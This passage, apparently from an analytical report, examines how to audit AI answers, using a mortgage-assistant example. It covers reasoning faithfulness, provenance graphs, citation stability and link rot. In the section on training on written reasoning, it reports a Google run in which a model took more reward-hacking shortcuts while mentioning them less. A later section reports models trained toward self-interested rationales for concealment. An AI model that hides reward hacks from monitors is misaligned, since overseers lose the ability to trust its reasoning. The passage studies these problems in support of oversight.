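| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |

People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that the other kinds of explanation persuade people without informing them. Their figures fit that conclusion fairly well for the one-sided argument, which increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. They don't fit it for the full reasoning text, which increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw the reasoning text were right 60.4% of the time, as often as people who saw both sides. With groups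 this small, differences of a few points could easily be chance, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that reasoning text made people worse at spotting wrong answers.

How helpful people found an explanation was a poor guide to how much it helped them. Participants said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning text, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning text helpful and only 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they were right less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). Most of the answers that came with unhelpful text were wrong, so confusing text may have served as a warning. Tidying up reasoning text before users see it might remove that warning without correcting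 the mistake.

### Missing steps and confident wording

Reasoning can leave out something important even when every statement in it is true. The arithmetic in the assistant's March answer is correct, but the answer doesn't mention that its test leaves out childcare. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often people notice such omissions. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, an AI model's moral judgement about it, and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

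Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with contradictions and 66.3% of those with invented details, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound texts. The low rate for missing steps would be expected if people check a text by looking for something wrong in it, because a missing step gives them nothing to object to. Some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, which wouldn't be much of a failure. Missing steps are also common. Using an AI judge, Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56–68% of the reasoning texts they collected from six models. Two people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts. When asked to find the planted errors, the same six models also had the most trouble with missing steps.

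People who missed an error agreed with the AI's verdict about as much as people who had seen sound reasoning. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.08 among people who missed the error, 4.21 among those who saw sound reasoning, and 3.30 among those who caught the error. The study doesn't show whether people agreed because they saw no error or looked less carefully because they already agreed.

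Park and colleagues also varied the tone, using words such as "might" in some texts and "definitely" in others. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of texts with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include the sound texts, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report any error, rather than worse at telling real errors from imagined ones, though either effect would lead users to miss real errors. Moral questions also have no answer that readers can look up, and tone may matter less when they can check the text against a document.

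The layout of reasoning also affects how well people check it, and users' preferences can mislead designers. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed reasoning in six formats to 50 people recruited in university classes. The most popular format, with 26% of the votes, stated a plan and then carried it out. Plain step-by-step text got 22%. When the researchers planted errors, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain text and 57.1% of the time in the plan format. They also reported errors in 7.7% of the error-free plain texts and 19.2% of the error-free plans. Participants most often chose a third format, which splits the problem into smaller ones, as the best for locating errors. They located 90.5% of the errors in it, but reported errors in 20.8% of its error-free texts, the highest rate of any format.

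Each format received at most 50 judgements in this part of the study, split between sound and flawed texts, and not every format contained errors from the same range of problems, so the exact ranking may be unreliable. Even so, a bank that asked customers which layout they liked would learn little about whether they could find a mistake in it.

### Reasoning text that is useful but hard to read

Developers also use reasoning text to train smaller models, and text that works for training may not suit a human reader. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of text for questions about events that overlap in time: raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1, summaries of that reasoning, explanations of it, and short program-generated texts that named the type of time relation in the question and quoted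 the fact that answers it. They trained four small models on each kind of text and asked 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate examples from 1 to 5.

Training on raw reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but people rated this reasoning the least interpretable. Their median rating for being able to follow each step without confusion was 3.46 for raw reasoning and 4.84 for the program's texts. They also found raw reasoning much more demanding than the program's texts (4.65 versus 2.31). People found the program's texts easiest to follow, but these texts were among the least useful for training.

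These ratings measure how legible the texts are to a particular group of readers, not how easy they are to check, because nobody had to find a mistake or compare a text with an independent record. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) contains an example of the difference. One question was where else a man worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A small model trained on the program's texts quoted the right fact but labelled the time relation "equal", as if the two periods were identical, instead of "during".

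The sentence with the wrong label is just as easy to read as the correct one would have been. It is checkable because a person or program can compare the label and the quoted fact with known correct values. A long, rambling text that quoted the same fact would be rated less readable, but anyone with the list of facts could still make that comparison. Poor legibility can make checking harder, though, because finding the quotation would take more effort.

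### Claims beside their evidence

If the effort of checking matters, putting each claim next to its evidence should help. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that breaks an AI answer and its source papers into claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and lists claims in the papers that the answer left out, since people tend to miss such omissions.

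The researchers recruited staff at NASA and analysed results from 26 of them. Each edited two AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration, one using PaperTrail and the other using a more ordinary interface that linked sentences in an answer to source text. Participants trusted the AI model less after using PaperTrail (3.68 on a seven-point scale) than after using the ordinary interface (4.22). But they didn't edit the drafts more. On a measure where 1 means that a draft stayed the same, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

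Participants were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and over half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others complained of slow responses and of a display too cluttered for a small laptop. Placing the evidence next to the claims may not have made checking easier in practice, because learning the interface and reading its many cards also took effort. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who took part, some because delays had kept them from using the features, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a faster version could do.

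The measure of behaviour also has a weakness, because it counts changed words rather than corrected mistakes. One participant questioned the system to verify its answers and then left the draft unchanged. This is scored as complete reliance, even though it was careful work if the draft was right. The study therefore shows that people became more wary, but not whether they became better at finding errors.

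*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, distinguishes three things that diverged in the PaperTrail results. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may need checking, verification is checking it, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few directly measured scepticism or verification. So when reliance falls, researchers often can't tell whether people checked the answer or just became suspicious of everything. Suspicion alone is also a problem, because a customer who rejects every answer will reject the correct ones.

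General warnings that an AI can make mistakes are mostly meant to make users more sceptical, and Blanchard and colleagues found their effects weak and mixed. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, although the evidence is limited. For the mortgage assistant, asking the customer beside the 3,000 figure whether it is still her monthly take-home pay would probably help her more than a standard warning under the answer. She could answer from memory, and if the bank put the relevant paragraph of its policy beside the 35% figure, she could check the cap almost as quickly.

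## Checking the argument and checking how the answer was produced

An investigator can audit the mortgage answer in two ways. Auditing the argument means checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion, in this case whether a payment of 954.83, an income of 3,000 and a cap of 35% really mean that the loan passes. Auditing the process means finding out what caused the assistant to write that answer. The two audits can give different results because a model may reach a well-supported conclusion for a reason unrelated to the evidence, just as a juror may vote for the right verdict because she wants to go home. The bank owes this customer a correction if the argument fails. A faulty process may also have affected other customers, even if this customer's answer was right.

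### Support and cause

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, set out a way to separate the two audits. Their survey covers 71 works on tracing AI agents, systems in which a language model searches documents, uses tools and may keep a memory between conversations. They describe one run of an agent as a graph, a set of points with labelled arrows between them. Some points are items, such as a document, a stored memory or the final answer, whose content a reader can compare with other content. Others are events with an actor and a time, such as a search or a call to a calculator. A log often puts both on a single line, but the graph separates the calculator call from its result, 954.83.

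The arrows, or relations, come in nine types. Five of them matter most for the difference between support and cause.

| Relation | Meaning | How an auditor can establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SUPPORT | The content of one item, taken as true, gives enough reason to accept a claim | Read both and judge |
| DERIVE | One item's content is a copy, summary or other transformation of another's | Compare the contents |
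| USE | The software supplied an item to a step | Read the log |
| DEPEND-ON | Without the item, or with a different one, the step would have gone differently | Run the step again with the item removed or changed |
| TRIGGER | Without the item or event, the step would not have happened | Run it again, or read the log if the software started the step automatically |

SUPPORT doesn't depend on what the agent did. The bank's lending policy supports the claim that the cap is 35% whether or not the assistant ever opened the policy. Auditors have to agree beforehand on a threshold for "enough" reason, because otherwise two of them could read the same documents and draw different graphs.

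Because a premise is "taken as true" when judging whether it supports a conclusion, a false premise can still support one. Suppose the assistant has stored the customer's income as 3,000, but she takes home 2,700. The stored figure still supports the conclusion that the loan passes, because the loan would pass if the figure were right. An audit of the argument therefore has to examine the premises as well as the step from the premises to the conclusion. When the investigator obtains a payslip showing 2,700, the graph gains two arrows, one showing that the payslip contradicts the stored income and one showing that it invalidates the claim that the loan passes, since the cap is now 945. The false figure stays in the graph, so a later reader can see that the answer relied on it and when it stopped being usable.

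### The older model behind these graphs

Graphs of this kind predate language models. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, published PROV-DM, a general model for recording where things come from. It has three kinds of point: entities, such as documents and figures; activities, which happen over a period of time; and agents, the people, organisations or software involved. An activity can use or generate an entity, and one entity can derive from another. In PROV's terms, the mortgage assistant's calculator call was an activity that used the loan amount and interest rate and generated the payment of 954.83.

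Wang and colleagues adopt these three relations (use, generation and derivation) unchanged and strengthen some others. PROV can record that a step used ten documents, but DEPEND-ON identifies the one that made a difference. In PROV, invalidation means that an entity has ceased to exist, whereas an auditor wants to mark a stored income as wrong and still be able to find it.

PROV has no equivalent of SUPPORT or CONTRADICT because it records how things were produced and does not compare their contents. A bank that relied on PROV alone could document every step behind the March answer but would have no standard place to record whether the figures justified it.

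### A false note in the mortgage case

Suppose the assistant keeps notes between conversations, and in one it has wrongly recorded that it already explained to this customer what the affordability test leaves out. It gave that explanation to someone else. Because of the note, the assistant omits its usual warning that the test ignores childcare and writes only that the loan is affordable. In the graph below, "figures" stands for the payment, the income and the cap together. USE and DEPEND-ON arrows run from a step to the item it drew on.

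```
                SUPPORT, DERIVE
  figures ---------------------------> answer
     ^                                    ^
     | USE, DEPEND-ON                     | GENERATE
     |                                    |
     +----------- writing step -----------+
                       |
                       | USE, DEPEND-ON
                       v
              stored note (false)
```

No SUPPORT arrow runs from the note to the answer, and none would even if the note were true, because having explained a test to a customer is no reason to think she can afford a loan. But the note did change the answer. An auditor who only compared 954.83 with 1,050 would find the comparison correct and might close the case without discovering why the customer misunderstood "affordable".

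The DEPEND-ON arrow from the writing step to the note is also the hardest to draw. The bank can confirm from a log that the software supplied the note, but that establishes only USE. To establish DEPEND-ON, the bank would have to run the same step without the note and see whether the warning came back. It would probably have to do this several times, because a model's wording varies from run to run.

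### What the evidence view drops and adds

An auditor of the argument doesn't need the whole graph. Wang and colleagues define a projection, a fixed procedure that turns the full graph G into a smaller evidence view, π(G). The procedure has three main parts:

1. Keep the relations that concern content: SUPPORT, CONTRADICT, INVALIDATE and DERIVE.
2. Drop the relations that concern the run: USE, GENERATE, DEPEND-ON, TRIGGER and UPDATE (which records that a new version replaced an old one).
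3. Add an arrow called SUPPORT-CANDIDATE from an item to a claim if content could have passed from one to the other through some step of the run, and the graph contains no SUPPORT or INVALIDATE arrow between them.

In the mortgage case, the writing step disappears and two connections remain.

```
  figures ------- SUPPORT, DERIVE -------> answer
  stored note ... SUPPORT-CANDIDATE .....> answer
```

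The software supplied the note to the writing step, which generated the answer, so the candidate arrow means only that something in the note could have ended up in the answer. The figures don't get a candidate arrow because the graph already contains a judgement that they support the answer.

The evidence view thus still shows the false note, but not that the note changed anything. If the assistant had ignored the note and left out the warning for some other reason, the evidence view would look the same. In general, many different runs lead to the same evidence view, so nobody can reconstruct the run from the view. In Wang and colleagues' example, the projection keeps seven of 20 arrows, drops 13 and adds four candidates. One candidate shows the auditor that a discredited memory may have reached the final answer. But the view no longer shows that an argument passed to a tool influenced what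 the tool call did, which a safety analyst would need to know.

Candidate arrows are likely to be very common, because many chat programs supply the model with everything in the conversation each time it writes. Every retrieved passage and stored note would then get a candidate arrow to the answer. These arrows are still useful as a list of things to check, but the scheme has no arrow meaning "someone checked this item, and it doesn't support the claim". After the investigator rules out the note as evidence, its candidate arrow stays the same, so the judgement goes unrecorded unless the bank writes it down somewhere else.

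It is also unclear how consistently different people would draw these graphs. None of the benchmarks in the survey includes correct answers for the full set of relations, so researchers have no ready way to measure this consistency.

### Which arrows come from a log

The arrows in a finished graph come from sources of very different quality, even though they can look equally reliable, so Wang and colleagues label each arrow with its origin. The software logs USE and GENERATE directly. DEPEND-ON is always inferred, either by rerunning a step or by following data through the system. SUPPORT is also inferred when a reviewer judges it, but when it comes from the model's own output, it is labeled "declared", the weakest origin.

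A link under an AI answer is an example of declared support. Let CITED(d, c) mean that the model presented document d as support for claim c, and SUPPORTED(d, c) that a reviewer judged that it does support it. Two kinds of failure are then possible:

- **Citation error:** CITED(d, c) and not SUPPORTED(d, c).
- **Attribution gap:** SUPPORTED(d, c) and not CITED(d, c).

Linking the assistant's 35% cap to a page about savings accounts would be a citation error. If the assistant had the right policy page but gave no link, that would be an attribution gap, which inconveniences the customer but doesn't make the answer wrong.

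Wang and colleagues also treat reasoning text as a declaration. The model produces the text just as it produces the answer, and the text does not measure the computation behind either. If the assistant writes in its reasoning that it is skipping the warning because of the stored note, the investigator has a very good lead to test. But the note may still have been the cause even if the assistant never mentions it.

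### Measuring which reasoning steps mattered

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the output. If reasoning text were reliably faithful, it could provide much of the record needed to audit the process. Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. Du and colleagues point out that this test produces only one result for the whole response and requires an unnatural prompt. Their method compares how often a model reaches its original answer from different points in its reasoning, which gives a figure for every step.

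Let s be the question plus all the reasoning so far, and let a be the next step that the model wrote. V(s) is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same probability if it continues from s with step a already in place. The importance of the step is its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Du and colleagues estimate both probabilities from the 50 continuations at each point. For the two similar self-checks in the geometry problem, A was 0 for the first and about 0.42 for the second.

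The contrast is slightly less mysterious because the model questioned the general set-up of the problem in the first step and the coordinates of one particular point in the second. A reader who knew geometry could check the coordinates, find the sign error and guess that this was a turning point. But checking the argument would only support a guess about the process, which the resampling confirmed.

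Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate. When the true probability is near one half, each estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 10 points. In a response with hundreds of steps, many would appear to matter by chance. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting shifts by dividing the sequence of estimates into flat stretches. They count a step as consequential only if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the level by more than 10 points.

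Only about 2% of steps passed this test when Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered mathematics questions with its extended reasoning mode turned off. The share was even lower with the mode on.

A step with an advantage of 0 may still be essential to the argument. Suppose the assistant always calculates 35% of 3,000 correctly. If someone stops it just before the multiplication and then lets it continue, it will still multiply and reach the same answer. The step therefore has an advantage of 0, even though the conclusion needs the 1,050. Du and colleagues accept this and give a similar example, a logical formula whose parts a strong model always evaluates correctly. Advantage shows where a run could have gone another way, so it also differs from DEPEND-ON, which concerns what would have happened if an item had been missing or different.

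The same consideration weakens one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. With extended reasoning turned on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses in which the model had a better than even chance of a correct answer at every step rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more problems before its response begins. However, every continuation from the first step includes all the reasoning that the model goes on to write, so a high chance of success at that step doesn't show that the model has already solved the problem. Similarly, a student who is good at long division is likely to succeed at a problem she hasn't started, but she still has to work it out on paper.

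Advantage can be more informative when researchers also change what the model receives. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 personal stories whose writers most readers had judged to be in the wrong, with and without a hint that the writer was not in the wrong. The model said the writer was not in the wrong 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. Without the hint, 58% of its responses had at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with it. The hint had usually settled the answer before the model began reasoning, so the reasoning made little difference.

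The stored note in the mortgage case could have a similar effect. If it settles the wording before the assistant starts to reason, no step in the reasoning will stand out. To find the cause, the investigator would again need to run the model, this time without the note.

### Finding those steps by reading

Resampling a text with 300 steps takes 15,000 continuations, and the bank needs access to the model that gave the answer. Reading the text and picking out the important steps would take far less computation, so Du and colleagues tested whether AI models could do this.

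They first asked four models to act as judges and rate the advantage of each step. They then trained versions of the same four models, called critics, on measured values from five sets of mathematics problems. They tested how well each judge or critic ranked the consequential steps above the rest. Even a perfect reader couldn't get a perfect score, because the measurements contain noise. To estimate the highest realistic score, the researchers used half of the continuations to predict the results from the other half.

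The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the ceiling on held-out problems from the five familiar sets, and about a sixth on a new set. The critics did much better, but mainly when the reasoning had ended in a wrong answer. The table shows what share of the critics' top-ranked 0.5% of steps were actually consequential.

| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critics, familiar problem sets | 55–60% | 8–16% |
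| Ceiling, familiar problem sets | 61–62% | 72% |
| Critics, new problem set | 55–72% | 18–29% |
| Ceiling, new problem set | 61–62% | 56% |

For wrong answers, the critics' most confident choices were about as good as the noise allowed, but their less confident choices were worse. On a measure of the whole ranking, they scored 0.28–0.30 on the familiar problem sets, roughly half the ceiling of about 0.6. For right answers, they scored 0.065–0.10, against ceilings of 0.51–0.64.

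Du and colleagues suggest that the results for wrong answers may be good partly because the consequential step in those responses is often the one that states the final answer, which any reader can spot. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the step that made a correct solution work.

Larger critics did hardly better than small ones, which may mean that the wording contains little information about which steps mattered. Still, the models that wrote the reasoning had at most 8 billion parameters and mostly ran with extended reasoning turned off, and no people took part as readers. A bank assistant's reasoning about a loan might also be much shorter than a competition mathematics solution, which could make its important steps easier to find. The results are a good reason to distrust anyone who reads a long piece of reasoning and claims to know which sentence produced the answer,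 but they don't show that the text is useless as a source of hypotheses.

### Training on written reasoning

How a developer trains a model can also change what its reasoning text reveals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any production model. Google measured how often the model used reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

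During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Anyone monitoring the run by counting these words would have thought the model was improving.

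In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The effect could be much larger or smaller in other models, but an investigator can usefully ask any model's developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning text itself. If it did, the absence of a suspicious remark is weaker evidence that nothing suspicious happened.

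### Summaries of reasoning

The bank's investigator may get at most a readable summary of the reasoning text, as with Anthropic's models.

A summary adds another step between the process and the reader. In Wang and colleagues' terms, it derives from the reasoning text, which doesn't guarantee that it represents that text accurately. Suppose an investigator reads in a summary that the assistant took the 3,000 from the customer's message. This is one model's description of what another model wrote about where it got the number, and either the summary or the reasoning text could be wrong.

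The investigator also can no longer measure advantage, because V(s) and Q(s, a) require the exact text up to a given step. Continuing from a summary would show how the model responds to the summary, which it never saw when it wrote the answer.

A summary must leave out most of the steps, and it could easily leave out the wrong ones. In Du and colleagues' experiments, judges who had the complete text missed many of the steps that had changed the outcome. A model that writes summaries also has to work from the wording, so it might drop the same steps, although the experiments didn't test summaries.

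Omissions are particularly hard to interpret. If the summary of the March reasoning doesn't mention the stored note, the assistant may have ignored the note, followed it without writing about it, or written about it in a sentence that the summary left out. The full text would at least rule out the last possibility. Google could calculate what share of the shortcuts in its training run went unmentioned because it could compare the model's full reasoning with its solutions. A customer who sees only summaries can't make that comparison.

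A summary can be enough for auditing the argument. An investigator who reads in it that the loan passes because 954.83 is below 1,050 can check the figures against the bank's records and consider whether they justify the conclusion, even if the model reached that conclusion some other way.

### The rationale as an account

*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that a rationale can be useful to auditors even if the model produced it after the fact. The paper starts from a theory of accountability in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum judges the explanation the actor offers because it can't observe what went on inside the actor's head. The paper proposes treating an AI system as a "proxy actor" in this relationship. It presents this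 as an auditing method and doesn't claim that the system is a person or bears moral responsibility.

To show what such an audit could find, the researchers further trained three models with 9 to 12 billion parameters on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating. One version of each model was trained on ordinary rules from an existing dataset, and another on rules that an AI model had rewritten to favour breaking norms. The researchers then gave the models dilemmas in which an assistant discovers a secret, such as favouritism in a hiring decision, and must reveal or conceal it. Two of the researchers classified a sample of the models' rationales without knowing which version had produced them.

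Of the original LLaMA-3.2-11B's rationales, 40% appealed to safety rules and another 40% to moral principles. After the norm-breaking training, 85% appealed to self-interest, such as protecting someone's reputation. The effect was weaker in Qwen-3.5-9B, which still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time. Each percentage comes from only about 20 rationales, but the change in LLaMA is too large to attribute to chance.

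A rationale can therefore give an auditor a clue about a model's training. If a bank's assistant began to justify its advice by the need to protect the bank's reputation, someone should check its training data and instructions. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to trace the link between training and rationales through vocabulary, with less convincing results. Words for self-interest had similar relative frequencies in the norm-breaking training data and the resulting answers, with correlations of 0.81–0.90. But the phrases that best distinguished the two kinds of training ranked in roughly the reverse order of importance in the answers. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the norms from the effect of the writing style of the model that rewrote them.

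Because the researchers controlled the training, the experiment provides causal evidence that training changed the rationales, but not that the rationales produced the choices. Nguyen and colleagues write that the same act of concealment can come from professional compliance or from self-preservation, and that the rationale shows which. A stated reason can't establish this alone, because a claim about motive is a claim about cause. They also note that the rationales may not capture the model's internal states.

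A model also differs from an official who has to give reasons, because people can hold the official to her reasons the next time a similar case comes up. In the experiment, an instruction to value honesty and fairness made every version of LLaMA justify all its choices by moral principles, including the version that had mostly appealed to self-interest. A rationale that changes so easily with the instructions doesn't bind anyone unless the organisation that deploys the model adopts it as its own. Nguyen and colleagues similarly hold that responsibility lies with the people who choose the data, the training and the instructions.

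Their approach is useful for auditing the argument. In March, the assistant gave the reason that the payment is below the cap. The investigator can hold the bank to that reason and ask whether it justifies telling a customer that a loan is affordable. It arguably doesn't, since it leaves out childcare, and the bank can't escape the criticism by suggesting that the model may have had better, unstated reasons. The investigator can reach this finding without learning about the stored note. But unless somebody also audits the process, the note will stay in the assistant's memory, and the next answer the customer gets may also lack the warning.

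## References that keep pointing to the same source, claim or term

In both audits, the investigator goes back to the material the assistant used, so the references have to lead to that same material. Suppose the March answer linked to the lending policy on the bank's website as the source for its 35% cap. In June the bank lowers the cap to 30% and edits the page without changing its address. In September the investigator follows the link, reads 30% and calculates a limit of 900. The payment of 954.83 is above that limit, so the investigator wrongly concludes that the assistant broke the bank's rule. The limit in March was 1,050, and the answer complied with it.

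The investigator had no reason to suspect a problem, because the link opened a genuine page and the arithmetic was right. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the bank had raised its cap from 30% to 35% in June, a March answer that broke the rule in force at the time would look fine in September.

### Three tests for a reference

A stable reference is one that a later reader can resolve to the same thing the system used. To resolve a reference is to get from it to the item, for example by opening a link. A stable reference has to pass three tests:

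1. It still resolves when the later reader needs it.
2. It resolves to the same content.
3. It picks out the exact passage or claim that the answer relied on.

The link in the March answer still worked in September, but it led to different content. It also didn't identify a specific passage. A lending policy can run to dozens of pages and might set separate caps for first-time buyers and landlords, so an investigator with the right version could still compare the payment with the wrong cap.

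A nominal reference is a label whose target can change while the label stays the same, such as a web address, "the lending policy", "today's rate" or most AI model names. A content-addressed reference is an identifier computed from the item itself, so any change to the item changes the identifier. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a software system whose list of components had the wrong release name, a nominal reference, for twelve releases in a row, even though every content-addressed entry on the list was correct.

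### How a hash identifies a document

Content-addressed references usually rely on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The bank could use one for its lending policy as follows:

1. The bank saves the policy as a file, which a computer stores as a long sequence of numbers.
2. It runs a public procedure called a hash function over the file. A common one, SHA-256, takes the file in small blocks, mixes each block into a running result, and gives the final result as 64 letters and digits.
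3. It keeps the file and writes the hash into its record of the March answer.
4. In September the investigator runs SHA-256 over the copy of the policy that the bank hands over, and compares the result with the hash in the record.

If the two hashes match, the investigator can treat the file as the one the bank saved in March. Two different files could in theory share a hash, but there are about 10^77 possible SHA-256 hashes, and nobody has published a way to find such a pair. Even a small edit, such as changing 35 to 30 in the policy, produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

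Nobody can turn a hash back into the document, so the bank has to keep the file too. With only the hash, the investigator could tell that the September page differs from the March policy, but couldn't recover the March text. A matching hash also doesn't prove that the file was the policy in force or that the assistant read it.

A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. A hash depends on every character in a file, so a new date in the footer changes the hash even if the policy is the same. Live web pages often change in small ways like this between visits. The bank should therefore hash a saved copy, and an investigator who finds a mismatch should check what changed before drawing any conclusion.

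The record should also name the hash function, since a function that is safe today may not stay safe. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reads the US government's related warning as mainly about certain elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on encryption keys and sign documents. The list of suspect algorithms he quotes contains no hash function. If a hash function came under suspicion, a bank that knew which records used it could rehash the stored files with a newer function, ideally while the old hashes were still trustworthy.

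### Dead links and changed pages

The bank's page was still there after six months, but many links die within a few years. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. Other samples give different rates. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a study of 27.3 million addresses, some dating from 1996, about 65% of which were dead in 2023. It also cites an analysis of *New York Times* articles, where 25% of all links to specific pages and 72% of those from 1998 had died.

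The highest rate comes from *Where did the old web go?* (2026), by the link-shortening company 0.mk. The company followed 655,178 links that its users, mostly in Macedonia, had created between 2009 and 2014, and 76.7% didn't load. Some of those sites may only have blocked the company's software, but the links that did load included login screens and abandoned domains full of advertisements.

Whether a link keeps working also depends on where the document is kept. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) examined links to the software and data behind research papers. Links to temporary file-sharing drives were dead most often, at 32.6%. Material on GitHub, a site for storing code, disappears only if its owners delete or hide it. Links in older papers were also more likely to be dead, at 29.8% for papers from 2017 compared with 4.8% for papers from 2022.

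Fewer studies measure whether pages that still load have changed, although such a change was the problem in the mortgage case. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) reports that Jones and colleagues found in 2016 that over 75% of the web references they checked in scholarly writing led to content that had changed since the author cited it. A later study of doctoral theses found changes in about half of the references and dead links in 23%. Many of the changes may have been trivial, so these figures don't measure how often a page had stopped supporting the claim it was cited for.

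Ordinary link-checking software misses such changes because it only tests whether the server returns a page. According to *SemLink* (2026), the pages that pass include parked domains, generic home pages and error messages that the server labels as successes. For a complaint that arrives within months, a changed page is probably a bigger risk than a dead one. The investigator will notice a dead link and ask the bank for the document, but nothing prompts them to ask when the page opens normally.

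### What each kind of reference can do

Writers have several other ways to refer to a document, each with its own weakness.

| Reference | Does it still resolve? | Is the content the same? | Does it give the exact passage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web address | Often not after some years | Not necessarily | Usually not |
| DOI | Usually, if the publisher keeps the forwarding address current | Not necessarily | No |
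| Dated archive copy | As long as the archive keeps it available | Yes, as saved on that date | No |
| Hash | Only if someone keeps the file | Yes, if the hashes match | Only if it covers just that passage |
| Quoted passage | It is already in the record | Only the quoted words, if accurate | Yes |

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent label for a publication, most often a journal article. Artificial Wasteland's *Whether the Source Still Says It*, a personal web project, points out that a DOI is a redirect and not a document. A publisher that moves an article can update the redirect so that the DOI keeps working. But it can also correct the article without changing the DOI, so a reader who needs the original wording has to know which version the author used.

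An archive copy preserves a page as it was on a particular day, but the best-known archive, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, doesn't hold everything. Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) reports that Reddit and some large news organisations, including *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, now restrict readers' access to their material through the archive, largely because they worry that AI companies will take it from there. A bank's internal policy would never have been in a public archive. Even when copies exist, ones from January and July wouldn't show which cap applied in March.

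A quotation can still be read after everything else is lost, but it doesn't prove that the source ever contained those words. It can also mislead by leaving out context. For example, "Payments may not exceed 35% of net income" might come just before a sentence that sets a lower cap for customers with dependants.

No single kind of reference passes all three tests, but the bank can combine several with little effort. For the 35% figure, it could record the policy's title and version, the page's address, the time the assistant retrieved it, the hash and the name of the hash function, the location of the saved copy, the section number, and the sentence that states the cap. Azarang did part of this for a survey of 47 software platforms, recording a hash and a retrieval date for every page he consulted.

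### Four ways an AI citation can fail

References in AI answers can also be wrong from the start. The source may not exist, the link may fail, the source may not support the claim, or the system may have added the source after forming its answer. A single figure for "citation accuracy" may not distinguish between these problems.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separate invented sources from dead links. They tested the web addresses cited by ten AI systems, including two research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine. An archived copy from any date showed that the page had once existed, so they counted the address as invented only if they found no copy. The table shows five of the ten systems.

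| System | Addresses that failed | Probably invented | Once real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
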